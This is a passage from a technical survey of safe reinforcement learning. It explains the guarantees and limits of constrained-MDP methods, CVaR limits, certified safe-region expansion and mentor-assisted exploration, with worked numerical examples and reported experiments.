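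The agent then switches to the safe policy, and λ falls until the risky policy looks better again. From then on, the agent uses the risky policy in about one episode in five. Its average cost is exactly 0.01, but in each risky episode the chance of catastrophe is five times the limit. A larger α shortens the first phase but makes λ more sensitive to noise in the measured costs.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that standard Lagrangian methods can keep oscillating in this way, because only the average of their policies is sure to converge. The researchers add terms to the Lagrangian that favour random policies and discourage extreme values of λ. They prove that, with these terms, the total excess cost grows more slowly than the number of episodes, even when safe episodes can't offset unsafe ones. In their experiments in small environments,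 the standard algorithms did not achieve this.

Another remedy is to adjust λ with a PID controller, which also responds to how fast the cost is changing. In the CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues found that this version violated the limit less during training than the ordinary Lagrangian method on every task where either method violated it.

### Limiting each update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) calculates a new penalty weight at every update instead of adjusting an old one. It uses data from the current policy to predict the next policy's cost, and it keeps the two policies similar so that the prediction stays roughly accurate. Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update solves this problem exactly, then

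J_C(next policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

Here δ limits the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. The symbol ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then following the old one.

The bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, it allows an expected cost of 14 above the limit. If a catastrophe costs 1 and ends the episode, the expected cost cannot exceed 1, so every policy satisfies the bound. Reducing the permitted excess to 0.01 would require a δ of about five billionths. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that keeps every policy within the limit if the first one is, but they don't use it because its steps would be too small in practice.

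The practical algorithm loses part of even the looser guarantee. It uses a straight-line approximation of the cost, estimated from sampled episodes, so a catastrophe missing from those episodes can't influence the update. If errors push the policy over the limit, a recovery step reduces the cost regardless of reward. The researchers also added the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state to the cost, as a safety margin.

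In simulations, CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it. The Lagrangian method kept a four-legged robot roughly within the limit for about 350 updates, but the cost jumped when the robot learned to run.

### Final policy, average or every episode

A cost limit can apply to the final policy, to the average over training or to the policy used in each episode. The table shows what each version allows in 10,000 training episodes if a catastrophe costs 1 and d = 0.01.

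| What the limit applies to | Catastrophes allowed during training |
|---|---|
| The final policy | Any number |
| The average over training | About 100, possibly all in the first 100 episodes |
| The policy in every episode | About 100 on average, with a risk of at most 1 per cent in each episode |

Even a guarantee about the final policy can allow a small violation of the limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) calls this relaxed feasibility, as opposed to strict feasibility, which allows no violation.

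A limit on the average lets very safe episodes compensate for dangerous ones, which *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls error cancellation. A stricter measure adds up only the excesses:

total violation = Σ max(0, J_C(πₖ) − d),

where πₖ is the policy in episode k. Many theorems limit this sum to the order of √K over K episodes. Ignoring constants, a million episodes could then bring 1,000 catastrophes on top of the 10,000 that the limit already allows.

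Catastrophes can still happen when the total violation is zero. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees with high probability that every policy the agent uses has an expected cost within the limit, but notes that the cost of an individual episode can exceed it. The methods in the next section aim for safety at every step, which is stricter. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) shows that this requirement amounts to assigning a cost to every step outside a safe set and setting the limit to zero.

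### A safe baseline with slack

To stay within the limit from the first episode, an agent needs a policy that it already knows to be safe. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) points out, for a related problem, that without one even the first choice may be unsafe. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) suggests that doing nothing will often work as this policy.

The known policy, or baseline, also needs slack, meaning an expected cost strictly below the limit. Slater's condition is the requirement that at least one such policy exists. The slack allows the agent to try policies whose costs it doesn't yet know.

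*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that uses the gap between the baseline policy's expected cost and the limit. The agent repeats the baseline until even a pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost is closer to its true cost than to the limit. From then on, it chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. With high probability, no policy it uses has an expected cost above the limit.

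Another method mixes the baseline with a new policy at random. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, analyse a rule under which the agent uses the baseline for a whole episode with probability

(w − d)/(w − b),

where b is the baseline's cost and w is a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost. At the junction with a reset, the known door has b = 0 and the unknown door could be catastrophic, so w = 1. With d = 0.01, the agent may open the unknown door in 1 per cent of episodes. The expected cost stays within the limit even if that door always hides a catastrophe, but there is about a 95 per cent chance that the agent opens it within 300 episodes. These theorems assume a reset after every episode. Without one, a single opening could trap the agent permanently.

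Smaller slack makes learning slower. In Liu and colleagues' bound, the main part of the regret is proportional to √K divided by the baseline's slack, so reducing the slack from 0.1 to 0.01 makes it ten times as large. Zuo and Stradi improve on this with an algorithm that first searches, without exceeding the limit, for a policy with more slack and then uses that policy as its baseline. If s is the original baseline's slack and ρ is the largest slack any policy has, their regret after T episodes is of the order of

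√T/ρ + 1/(sρ),

ignoring logarithms and the size of the environment. For T = 1,000,000, s = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, this is 2,200, compared with 100,000 for √T/s. They also prove that no algorithm that stays within the limit can improve on how this bound depends on T, s and ρ.

This improvement doesn't help much with rare catastrophes, because slack can never exceed the limit. If a catastrophe costs 1 and d = 0.001, even a perfectly safe baseline has a slack of only 0.001. Both terms of the formula are then a million, as large as the number of episodes, so the bound rules out almost nothing. If d = 0, no policy has any slack and the theorem doesn't apply.

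The theorems also require a maximum cost per step. If a catastrophe is assigned 1,000 times the cost of an ordinary violation and the limit stays the same, rescaling all costs to lie between 0 and 1 divides the slack by 1,000.

An agent may know that some policy has slack, meaning its expected cost is below the limit, without knowing which policy that is. In that case, Liu and colleagues' algorithm can still keep the total violation below a fixed bound, however long training lasts. But their measure of violation lets episodes under the limit offset episodes over it, and the bound can be very large. With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a slack of 0.1, its main term is about 20 billion, ignoring constant factors and logarithms.

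Some guarantees hold without any slack. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) achieves regret and total violation of the order of √T when the constraints come from a fixed distribution, even if episodes under the limit don't offset episodes over it. But zero violation may be impossible without slack. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) shows that it requires Slater's condition for agents that learn from a fixed set of data.

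### Limiting the worst episodes

The average cost can also be low even when a few episodes have very high costs. If 90 of 100 episodes have zero cost and the other ten have a cost of 100 each, the average is only 10. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen fraction of episodes with the highest costs. In this example, CVaR₀.₁, the average over the worst tenth, is 100.

For a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't, CVaR adds little. If the catastrophe costs 1 and has probability p, with p no greater than α, then CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes, is p/α. Requiring CVaR₀.₁ ≤ 0.01 is therefore the same as lowering the limit on expected cost from 0.01 to 0.001. CVaR is more useful when costs vary in size, because it can be higher for a few large violations than for many small ones with the same average cost.

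In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes (CVaR₀.₁) for the final policies of five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. The limit on expected cost was 25 per episode, and the worst tenth averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times that limit. In one task, CPO's average cost of 19 was within the limit, but its worst tenth averaged 139. Stronger or tail-aware constraints did not solve the problem, because the agents stopped earning reward before the worst episodes came within the limit.

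Tasks that involved running under a speed limit were easier. Tetteh and Fleming's own method, which penalises the predicted cost of bad outcomes, kept CVaR₀.₁ within the cost limit in every run on three of four such tasks. They suggest that the difference depends on how often an agent can be both safe and successful in the same episode. This was common in the running tasks and rare in navigation.

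Each test used 100 episodes. A catastrophe that occurs in one episode in a thousand would be missing from about 90 per cent of such tests, and CVaR can't reflect a danger that never appears in the data.

### Violations during training

Much of the experimental evidence comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues introduced in 2019, and its successors Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX. In the Safety-Gymnasium tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes, violations include touching or moving hazards, leaving a safe area and exceeding a speed limit. When each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a limit of 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. These experiments therefore test whether agents can control frequent, minor harm more than whether they can avoid a single catastrophe.

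Even final policies often exceed their limits. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safety methods on eight CRAX tasks at three difficulty levels. The ordinary Lagrangian method ended within the limit in 96 per cent of cases but did not earn high rewards. P3O most often earned the highest reward among methods that met the limit, but it met the limit in only 71 per cent of cases. A fixed penalty worked in 88 per cent of the easiest tasks and 25 per cent of the hardest.

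*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) makes each policy update more pessimistic to try to reduce harm during training. Before each update, it finds a similar policy that the data suggest would do worse, and calculates the direction of improvement from that policy. This gives rare bad actions more influence on the update. In a simplified case with one-dimensional actions and a perturbation of 0.1, an action three standard deviations from the policy's average has about 30 per cent more influence than usual if it turns out badly, and 24 per cent less if it turns out well.

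Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to existing methods, including CPO and a Lagrangian method, and counted costs throughout training. SHAPO improved safety, reward or both on two Safety Gym tasks and two walking tasks. In separate tests on the Safety Gym tasks, a similar change to the value estimates alone did not make exploration safer, which suggests that the safety gain came from the pessimistic policy updates. The researchers tuned SHAPO's settings but kept the original methods' settings, which others had already optimised, so some of the improvement may come from the extra tuning.

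SHAPO does not guarantee a maximum number of catastrophes. In the harder walking task, a fall adds a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and the 95th percentile of episode costs remained close to 1. At least about 5% of episodes therefore still ended in a fall, whereas a limit of 0.01 on expected cost would allow only 1%.

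## What do methods that expand a certified safe region guarantee?

A limit on expected cost still allows some episodes to end in catastrophe. A stricter approach lets the agent visit only states that can be certified as safe from its data and some stated assumptions. The certified region starts small and grows as the agent learns.

### The chance of getting back

Moldovan and Abbeel, who objected that almost all exploration methods assume any mistake can be undone, made the ability to return a condition on the agent's behaviour. In their framework, the agent sets out from a home state, and someone may recall it at a random time T. A policy is safe at level δ if the agent also has a return policy for which

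P(the return policy reaches home from the state at time T) ≥ δ.

This probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. At the junction without a reset, an agent that gives the unknown door a 30 per cent chance of being a trap is allowed to open it at δ = 0.7 but not at δ = 0.98.

The condition applies to whole policies because a list of safe states and actions would not be enough. If crossing a weak bridge once carries a 1 per cent risk, crossing it a hundred times carries a 63 per cent risk. The agent also needs a single return policy that works well enough across all the environments it considers possible. Suppose two maps are equally likely, and the way home is on the left in one and on the right in the other. A way home exists on both maps, but an agent that can't undo a wrong turn has only an even chance of finding it.

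Checking the condition exactly is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this with a maze built from a logical formula. The agent can leave a location only if that location's variable is true, and on its way home it must pass through one true variable from each clause. If every combination of true and false is equally likely, the agent has some chance of getting home only if one of them satisfies the formula. Deciding whether one does is the satisfiability problem, which also made the earlier corridor of switches hard.

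Their algorithm therefore plans with an average of the possible environments and subtracts a correction for uncertainty. Suppose the only way back is up a ledge that the agent either can always climb (with probability 0.8) or can never climb. The average model treats every attempt as a fresh 80 per cent chance, so with enough attempts the return looks certain. The correction subtracts 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 for each attempt, and the estimated chance of return, v, becomes

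v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32,

which gives v = 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the estimate is on the safe side. The price is that at δ = 0.7 the agent refuses a move that it could have made.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested this in grids where each square had a height from 1 to 5. The agent could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it saw the heights of neighbouring squares. An explorer adapted from R-max dropped into low ground and got stuck. The safe explorer dropped only after it had seen a way back, and it uncovered a larger share of the map in randomly generated grids. Safety helped exploration here because an agent that is stuck can't explore any further.

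They then simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a 2 km by 1 km map of Mars. The table shows how much each version reduced uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 limit to the average model, without the correction, did just as badly. The setting that yielded the most information allowed a 30 per cent chance of not returning, which would be too high for most owners of a real rover.

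Even a δ of 0.98 may allow a large total risk. In the published algorithm, the agent replans after every step and takes its current position as the new home. If 50 of those steps each carried an independent 2 per cent risk of leaving the agent unable to return, it would have a 36 per cent chance of getting through all of them safely.

### Certifying a new state from an old one

The rover needed prior probabilities for the height of every square. SafeMDP, which Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause introduced in 2016, relies instead on the assumption that nearby states are about equally safe. SafeMDP and its successors maintain a safe set of states that the data and the assumptions certify as safe so far. The set starts with at least one state already known to be safe.

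A recent algorithm of this kind is CoLSafe-MDP, by Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*. Each state s has a fixed safety value g(s), such as how level the ground is, and the state is safe if g(s) is at least a threshold h. The agent knows where every action leads. It doesn't know the safety values, but it can take noisy measurements of them where it stands, and it assumes that g changes by at most L per unit of distance. From the measurements it calculates a lower confidence bound l(s′), a number that g(s′) is very unlikely to be below. It can then certify a new state s if some state s′ in the safe set satisfies

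l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h.

Suppose the bound at a known state is 0.8, L is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. At distance d, the safety value is at least 0.8 − 0.5d, which is at least 0.3 up to distance 1, so the agent can certify every state within that distance. At the outer edge, it knows only that the value is at least 0.3, so it can't certify anything farther away until it goes to the edge and takes measurements. If these raise the bound there to 0.6, it can certify states up to 0.6 beyond the edge.

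The agent must also have a way back, so it adds a state only if it can step there from the existing safe set and return through certified states. This keeps it out of traps, even harmless ones. It also rules out irreversible actions that Ray and colleagues wanted to allow, such as going through a one-way door to a better room. At the junction without a reset, the agent would leave the unknown door shut under this rule, but only because it would know in advance that the door has no way back.

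To calculate the lower bound, CoLSafe-MDP averages the measurements taken within a radius λ of a state and subtracts a margin

β = Lλ + (a term for noise, which shrinks roughly as 1/√N),

where N is the number of measurements. The first part is needed because the average includes neighbouring states, whose values may differ. Murali and colleagues' test on a grid of 400 cells used L = 0.08, λ = 1 and noise of 0.04. With these settings, the margin is about 0.33 after one measurement and 0.10 after 100, and it never falls below 0.08. An agent may therefore never be able to certify a state that is only just safe.

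The agent explores by going to the edge of the safe set, where it measures the state whose safety value is most uncertain. Once the uncertainty throughout the set is small enough, it stops exploring and maximises reward inside the set.

### Why every visited state is safe

Murali and colleagues first show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the confidence intervals are correct for every state and time step. (Here δ is the permitted chance of failure, whereas for Moldovan and Abbeel it was the required chance of success.) The rest of the proof is an induction that assumes the intervals are correct.

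The starting states are safe by assumption. Now suppose that every state in the safe set is safe at one step, and that the agent adds a state s at the next. It must have found some s′ in the old set that satisfied the rule. Because the intervals are correct, g(s′) is at least l(s′). Because safety changes no faster than L,

g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h.

The new state is therefore safe, and so is the whole enlarged set. The agent moves only within this set, so it never enters an unsafe state.

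These methods guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent ever visits is safe. The guarantee covers all visits jointly, so the risk doesn't build up over time. With δ = 0.05, an agent that explores for a million steps still has at least a 95 per cent chance of making no unsafe visits. In the remaining cases, at most 5 per cent, the guarantee doesn't limit how many unsafe visits the agent makes or how severe they are.

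In the 400-cell grid, reducing δ a thousandfold, from 0.05 to 0.00005, widens the noise part of the margin by at most 31 per cent, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. But δ covers only the risk of unlucky measurements, not the risk that L, the map or the assumed noise level is wrong, which may be much larger in practice.

In the 400-cell test, neither CoLSafe-MDP nor an older algorithm, SNO-MDP, entered an unsafe state. SNO-MDP uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values from nearby data and is less certain farther from the data. On a 40-by-40 grid of real Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe, CoLSafe-MDP had no violations and SNO-MDP had one. CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.8 seconds, while SNO-MDP took 10.7 seconds.

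This supports the assumptions less than it appears to, because Murali and colleagues reused the value of L from the artificial grid instead of deriving it from the terrain. They also report 1,979 certified states for CoLSafe-MDP, although the grid has only 1,600 cells, so the comparison with SNO-MDP's 674 is hard to interpret.

### Slippery ground

CoLSafe-MDP assumes that each action has one known result, but a rover on sand may skid into a neighbouring cell. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to actions with random results whose probabilities the agent knows. If an action sometimes ends in the cell beside its target, the agent may take it only if both cells are safe and have a way back.

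The agent must also be able to get back if it skids again on the way. The algorithm finds the states from which some action might bring the agent closer to the old safe set without any chance of leaving the candidate region. It removes the other states and repeats the check, since a removed state may have been part of another state's way back. From the states that remain, the agent can always choose actions that keep it inside the region and eventually return it to the old safe set with probability 1.

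This works when the number of states is finite. For continuous positions, Shinde and colleagues model skids as Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, and they drop the guarantee of return. They still require the agent to land somewhere safe with high probability. They also account for danger between two safe points. If safety changes by at most L per unit of distance, it can dip between them by up to L/2 times the step length, so they tighten the threshold by that amount. With L = 0.5 and steps of 0.2, the adjustment is 0.05.

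If the agent gets stuck, the method can reduce the number of standard deviations in its safety margin, for example by 1 per cent at a time down to a set minimum. After 69 such reductions, the margin is about half its original size. The agent may then reach its goal, but its route is less certain to be safe.

### Learning the dynamics at the same time

An agent that doesn't know what its actions do can't plan a certain way back. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, therefore certify whole policies instead of states. Their algorithm, ActSafe, learns a model of the dynamics and keeps track of every version of the model that fits the data. It uses a policy only if the expected cost stays within a limit d under the worst of these versions:

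max J_C(π, f) ≤ d, over all plausible models f.

Among the policies that pass, ActSafe first chooses those that lead to states where the model is most uncertain. In earlier methods, model uncertainty could lead an agent towards a hazard. In ActSafe, uncertainty also limits exploration, because a policy with very uncertain results has a high worst-case cost.

Suppose the limit on cost is 1. A cautious policy has a predicted cost of 0.3 and a worst case of 0.5, while a bolder one has a predicted cost of 0.7 and a worst case of 1.3. At first, the agent is allowed to use only the cautious policy. If the data it collects narrow the bolder policy's range to 0.5–0.9, the agent can use that policy too. An agent that only maximised reward might never collect those data, because it would have no reason to try cautious policies that are informative but earn little reward.

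ActSafe's theorem requires at least one policy that is safe from the start and a known limit on how irregular the dynamics can be. Under these conditions, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the policy in every episode has an expected cost of at most d. This is weaker than the guarantee for CoLSafe-MDP because it limits only the expected cost.

With a Gaussian process as its model, ActSafe stayed within the safety limits during ten exploratory episodes in each of two simulated tasks, swinging a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A version that relied on the model's average prediction broke the limits but earned more reward afterwards.

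For tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of neural networks. The tests by As and colleagues began with a warm-up of 200,000 steps (about 200 episodes) in which the agent did not have to be safe. After that, the limit was an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode. ActSafe violated this limit much less than the methods it was compared with, and in three tasks with rare rewards it exceeded it only once. Where a single catastrophe is unacceptable, the warm-up would have to take place in a simulator or under close supervision.

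Finding the worst plausible model is usually intractable, so *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a finite number of randomly drawn models instead. Its algorithm, SBSRL, uses a policy only if it is safe by a margin in every one of these models. With enough samples, at least one model is very likely to be close to the true dynamics, and a policy that is safe by that margin in a close model is also safe in reality.

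The theorem can require a very large number of samples. If each sample has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being close enough to the true dynamics, the agent needs about 3,000 samples to be 95 per cent sure that at least one is. Doubling the number of state variables squares that chance, so the agent needs about three million. The theorem also defines "close" very strictly. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, four state variables, noise of 0.1 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, and the starting policy's cost is 0.1 below the limit. One sample must then match the true dynamics everywhere to within 0.0000005.

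The experiments used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and only five networks in the neural version. SBSRL still stayed within its limits throughout training in the pendulum and cart tasks, whereas a version that checked only the average model did not. The main SBSRL experiments used a faster sampling method that the theorem does not cover.

SBSRL also differs from ActSafe in maximising reward from the start, rather than after an exploration phase. Each episode must still pass through a minimum amount of model uncertainty. This condition changes nothing if the most rewarding safe policy already meets it. When no safe policy can meet it any longer, little is left to learn and exploration stops.

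SBSRL was also tested on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. Training began with 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but slow policy. Over 75 further episodes in each of three runs, the car improved its reward and kept its collision cost within the limit, which allowed light contact with the tyres.

A high probability of being safe at each moment does not ensure a high probability of staying safe for a whole run. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) presents a method for learning the dynamics of systems with continuous random disturbances, such as a drone in turbulent air. The method guarantees that at each moment of a run, the probability of being in the safe region is at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, a different tenth of all runs could be outside the region at each of ten moments, so every run would be unsafe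 at some point even though the guarantee held throughout.

### When safety changes faster than assumed

The assumed rate L has to be nearly right, because an error by a factor of two can lead the agent into a catastrophe or prevent it from exploring at all. In the worked example, a bound of 0.8 certifies states up to distance 1 if L is 0.5. If the true rate is 1, a state at that distance could have a value as low as −0.2, below the threshold of 0.3, and the agent would get no warning before entering it. If the designer cautiously sets L to 1 when 0.5 is correct, the certified distance shrinks to 0.5, and on a grid whose cells are 1 apart, the agent can't leave its starting cell.

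Data can help estimate L, but measurements from a safe region show only how fast safety changes there. Brogat-Motte and colleagues, whose method needs a similar bound, suggest overestimating the bound when it is unknown and accepting slower exploration.

If L is wrong, the agent can also re-enter a state it has already measured as unsafe, because CoLSafe-MDP's safe set is designed never to shrink. Suppose the agent enters a certified state and measures −0.2 there. The neighbouring bound of 0.8 still certifies that state, so a later route may pass through it again. This can't happen if the assumptions hold, so the proof doesn't need to cover it. A designer could add a check that stops the agent when two nearby measurements differ by more than L and the noise allow.

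No useful L exists at a cliff edge. If safety drops from 0.8 to −99 between two neighbouring cells, L must be at least 99.8, and a bound of 0.8 then certifies states only up to a distance of 0.005. A measurement that changes gradually as the agent approaches the edge avoids this problem. The junction has no such signal, but in the island environment from the first section, the agent can use the distance to the nearest water, which changes by at most 1 per move. With L = 1 and a threshold of 1, a reading of 3 certifies every cell within two moves.

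CoLSafe-MDP's guarantee may also fail to cover rare accidents, because it treats safety as a fixed property of each state and assumes that extreme measurement errors are no more common than under a Gaussian distribution. A floor that gives way under one robot in fifty may seem firm in every measurement until it collapses. Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave abrupt changes, such as those in interactions between pedestrians and vehicles, to future work.

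### When the model is overconfident

The guarantees for unknown dynamics require the true dynamics to lie within the model's range of uncertainty, which neural networks don't ensure. The SBSRL paper states that its theorems don't carry over to its neural version. ActSafe's neural version adds a penalty for model disagreement, and the designer has to tune the penalty's weight.

Suppose an agent accepts a policy only if all five networks in an ensemble predict an acceptable cost, and each network has a 50 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a dangerous policy. If their errors were independent, all five would accept it only about 3 per cent of the time. But the networks learn from the same data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were identical, all five would accept it 50 per cent of the time. In a test by Diaz-Bone and colleagues, an ensemble's uncertainty collapsed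 between clusters of data, which shows how networks can come to share mistakes.

More data would correct the model, but the most important data come from near the dangerous states. The neural versions therefore start with a warm-up, recorded data or a simulator. In one test, ActSafe trained for 300,000 steps in a simulated environment and then moved to one with different motors and friction. It stayed safe with its full safety margin but was sometimes unsafe without the full margin.

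In practice, these safeguards reduce violations. SBSRL stayed within its cost limits throughout training in five simulated tasks, over 25 runs per task. In the cart task, using more than five networks left a wider safety margin and slightly reduced the reward. These tests measure average cost in familiar benchmarks, so they provide little evidence about rare catastrophes or conditions unlike the training data.

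### Safe places out of reach

Even if every assumption holds, the agent may miss the best part of its environment. Suppose four cells in a row have safety values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, and the safety threshold is 0.3. The fourth cell is the safest, but the agent can't reach it without crossing the third, which is unsafe. The theorems therefore guarantee a nearly optimal policy only within the region the agent can reach by safe steps. ActSafe and SBSRL certify policies, so the agent must be able to get from a safe starting policy to the better one through a series of safe policies.

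Uncertainty can also block a safe route. On a strip of land one cell wide, with water on both sides, the island agent's distance reading is always 1. A neighbouring cell could have a reading of 0, which means water, so the agent can't certify the next cell even if it is dry. Similarly, a larger safety margin in SBSRL can split one connected region of policies into several.

Brogat-Motte and colleagues measured how much a strict risk limit restricts learning. In a simulated two-dimensional system, their agent started from one safe control setting and tried 1,000 more. Across 1,000 randomly chosen settings, the mean squared error of its predicted probability of safety was 0.70 when it accepted a risk of 10 per cent, 0.37 at 50 per cent and 0.002 without a limit. The error was largest under the strictest limit because the agent was never allowed to try most settings. The agent can use a better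 region beyond an unsafe gap only if someone supplies a second safe starting point on the other side.

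## What can be guaranteed with a mentor or a safe fallback?

Besides giving the agent a safe starting point, outsiders can help it while it learns. A mentor is a person or policy that the agent can ask to act or to name a safe action. A fallback policy, which may do nothing, takes over when the agent's own choice looks too risky. This help gets around the impossibility theorems because the agent no longer has to try an unknown action to find out whether it is catastrophic. But the guarantees then depend on the mentor, or whoever chose the fallback, being right about dangers the agent has never encountered.

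### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Mentee, the agent that avoided the traps in the grid experiment by Cohen and colleagues, never explores on its own. At each step it either takes the action with the highest expected reward, given its current beliefs, or defers to the mentor. It keeps beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy, and defers more often when it expects to learn more from doing so.

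Let G be the information the agent expects to gain if the mentor acts for m steps in a row. The probability of deferring is a weighted average, over all lengths m, of

min(1, ηG/m),

where the designer sets η. Longer stretches matter because the agent may learn some facts only if the mentor acts several times in succession. The average also includes stretches that began a few steps earlier, which makes the agent more likely to let the mentor finish.

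Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee deferring to the mentor tends to zero, and that in the limit Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's. The first result holds because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. The second holds because Mentee eventually predicts accurately what would happen under the mentor's policy and under its own, so it would notice if its own were worse. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, and Mentee may surpass it. The proofs assume that Mentee's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy.

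In the experiment, the mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps and earned more reward than the mentor did. Mentee's prior also made it cautious. It assigned each unknown cell a 25 per cent chance of holding a trap, slightly above the true 20 per cent, and traps reduced reward so much that an agent with those beliefs had little reason to enter an unknown cell by itself.

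A more optimistic prior can lead Mentee into a trap. Suppose the mentor always uses the known door at the junction without a reset. Mentee soon learns to predict this and stops deferring. Because it treats its beliefs about the mentor and the environment as independent, it doesn't take the mentor's avoidance of the unknown door as evidence that the door is dangerous. If Mentee expects to gain 100 from a good door and lose 10,000 from a trap, and puts the chance of a trap at 0.5 per cent, it opens the unknown door. The theorem still holds afterwards, because it only compares Mentee with the mentor acting from Mentee's current position. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that poor generalisation may still destroy it when it acts for reward.

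They also explain why a mentor who acts may be more useful than one who blocks the agent's actions, as the human did in *Trial without Error*. A mentor may never take some complicated and dangerous sequence of actions because it is unfamiliar, but might not recognise the danger if the agent began that sequence. They consider blocking the better solution, however, if the mentor can reliably recognise dangerous actions.

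### Treating the advisor's habits as evidence

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) links the mentor's behavior to what is safe through the agent's hypotheses. Each hypothesis pairs an environment with a policy for the mentor, called the advisor, and that policy must be "sane" in that environment. A sane policy never takes an action that destroys long-run value, such as entering a trap, and in every state it takes one of the best long-run actions with probability above ε.

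The agent uses a form of posterior sampling, drawing a new hypothesis at the start of each interval. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If any hypothesis rules this out, the agent lets the advisor choose and observes the choice. It discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

Suppose the unknown door at the junction leads permanently to either a prize or a trap, and the agent considers both equally likely. The advisor opens the door 10 per cent of the time if it leads to a prize, and never if it leads to a trap. Whenever the agent draws the prize hypothesis, its best action under that hypothesis is to open the door, but it delegates because the door could still be a trap. If the door leads to a prize, the advisor will almost certainly open it within 44 delegations. If the advisor uses the known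 door all 44 times, the probability of a prize falls below 1 per cent. With η = 0.01, the agent then discards the prize hypothesis and never opens the door.

Kosoy proves a regret bound that allows for traps and doesn't require resets. If the agent's effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ) steps, its total regret grows at most like H^(3/4) and the number of times it delegates to the advisor grows roughly like H^(1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times as long therefore reduces the bound on average regret per step tenfold, while delegations increase only about tenfold. Regret is measured against following the best policy from the start, so it includes everything the agent loses by entering a trap. The agent can approach the best policy even when the advisor rarely chooses the best action, so it can do better than the advisor.

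The bound is useful only over very long horizons. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and ordinary mistakes that lose about one step's reward, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 only after about 550 billion steps, even ignoring a further constant factor. The theorem also covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses.

If none of the agent's hypotheses is true, the agent may not ask the advisor when it should. Suppose the unknown door is a trap, but under every hypothesis it is harmless and the advisor sometimes opens it. The check then lets the agent open the door without delegating, even though the real advisor would never open it.

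### Asking about unfamiliar states

An agent in the real world may never see exactly the same state twice. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar one. Let π(s) be the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s,a) the probability of avoiding a catastrophe after action a. They require

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

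This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000. The agent learns nothing about other sections from the mentor's answer in one. If it asks 1,000 times in a million steps, it must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. A wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it. Plaut and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm that asks the mentor on a share of steps tending to zero, there are environments in which the chance of catastrophe approaches 1.

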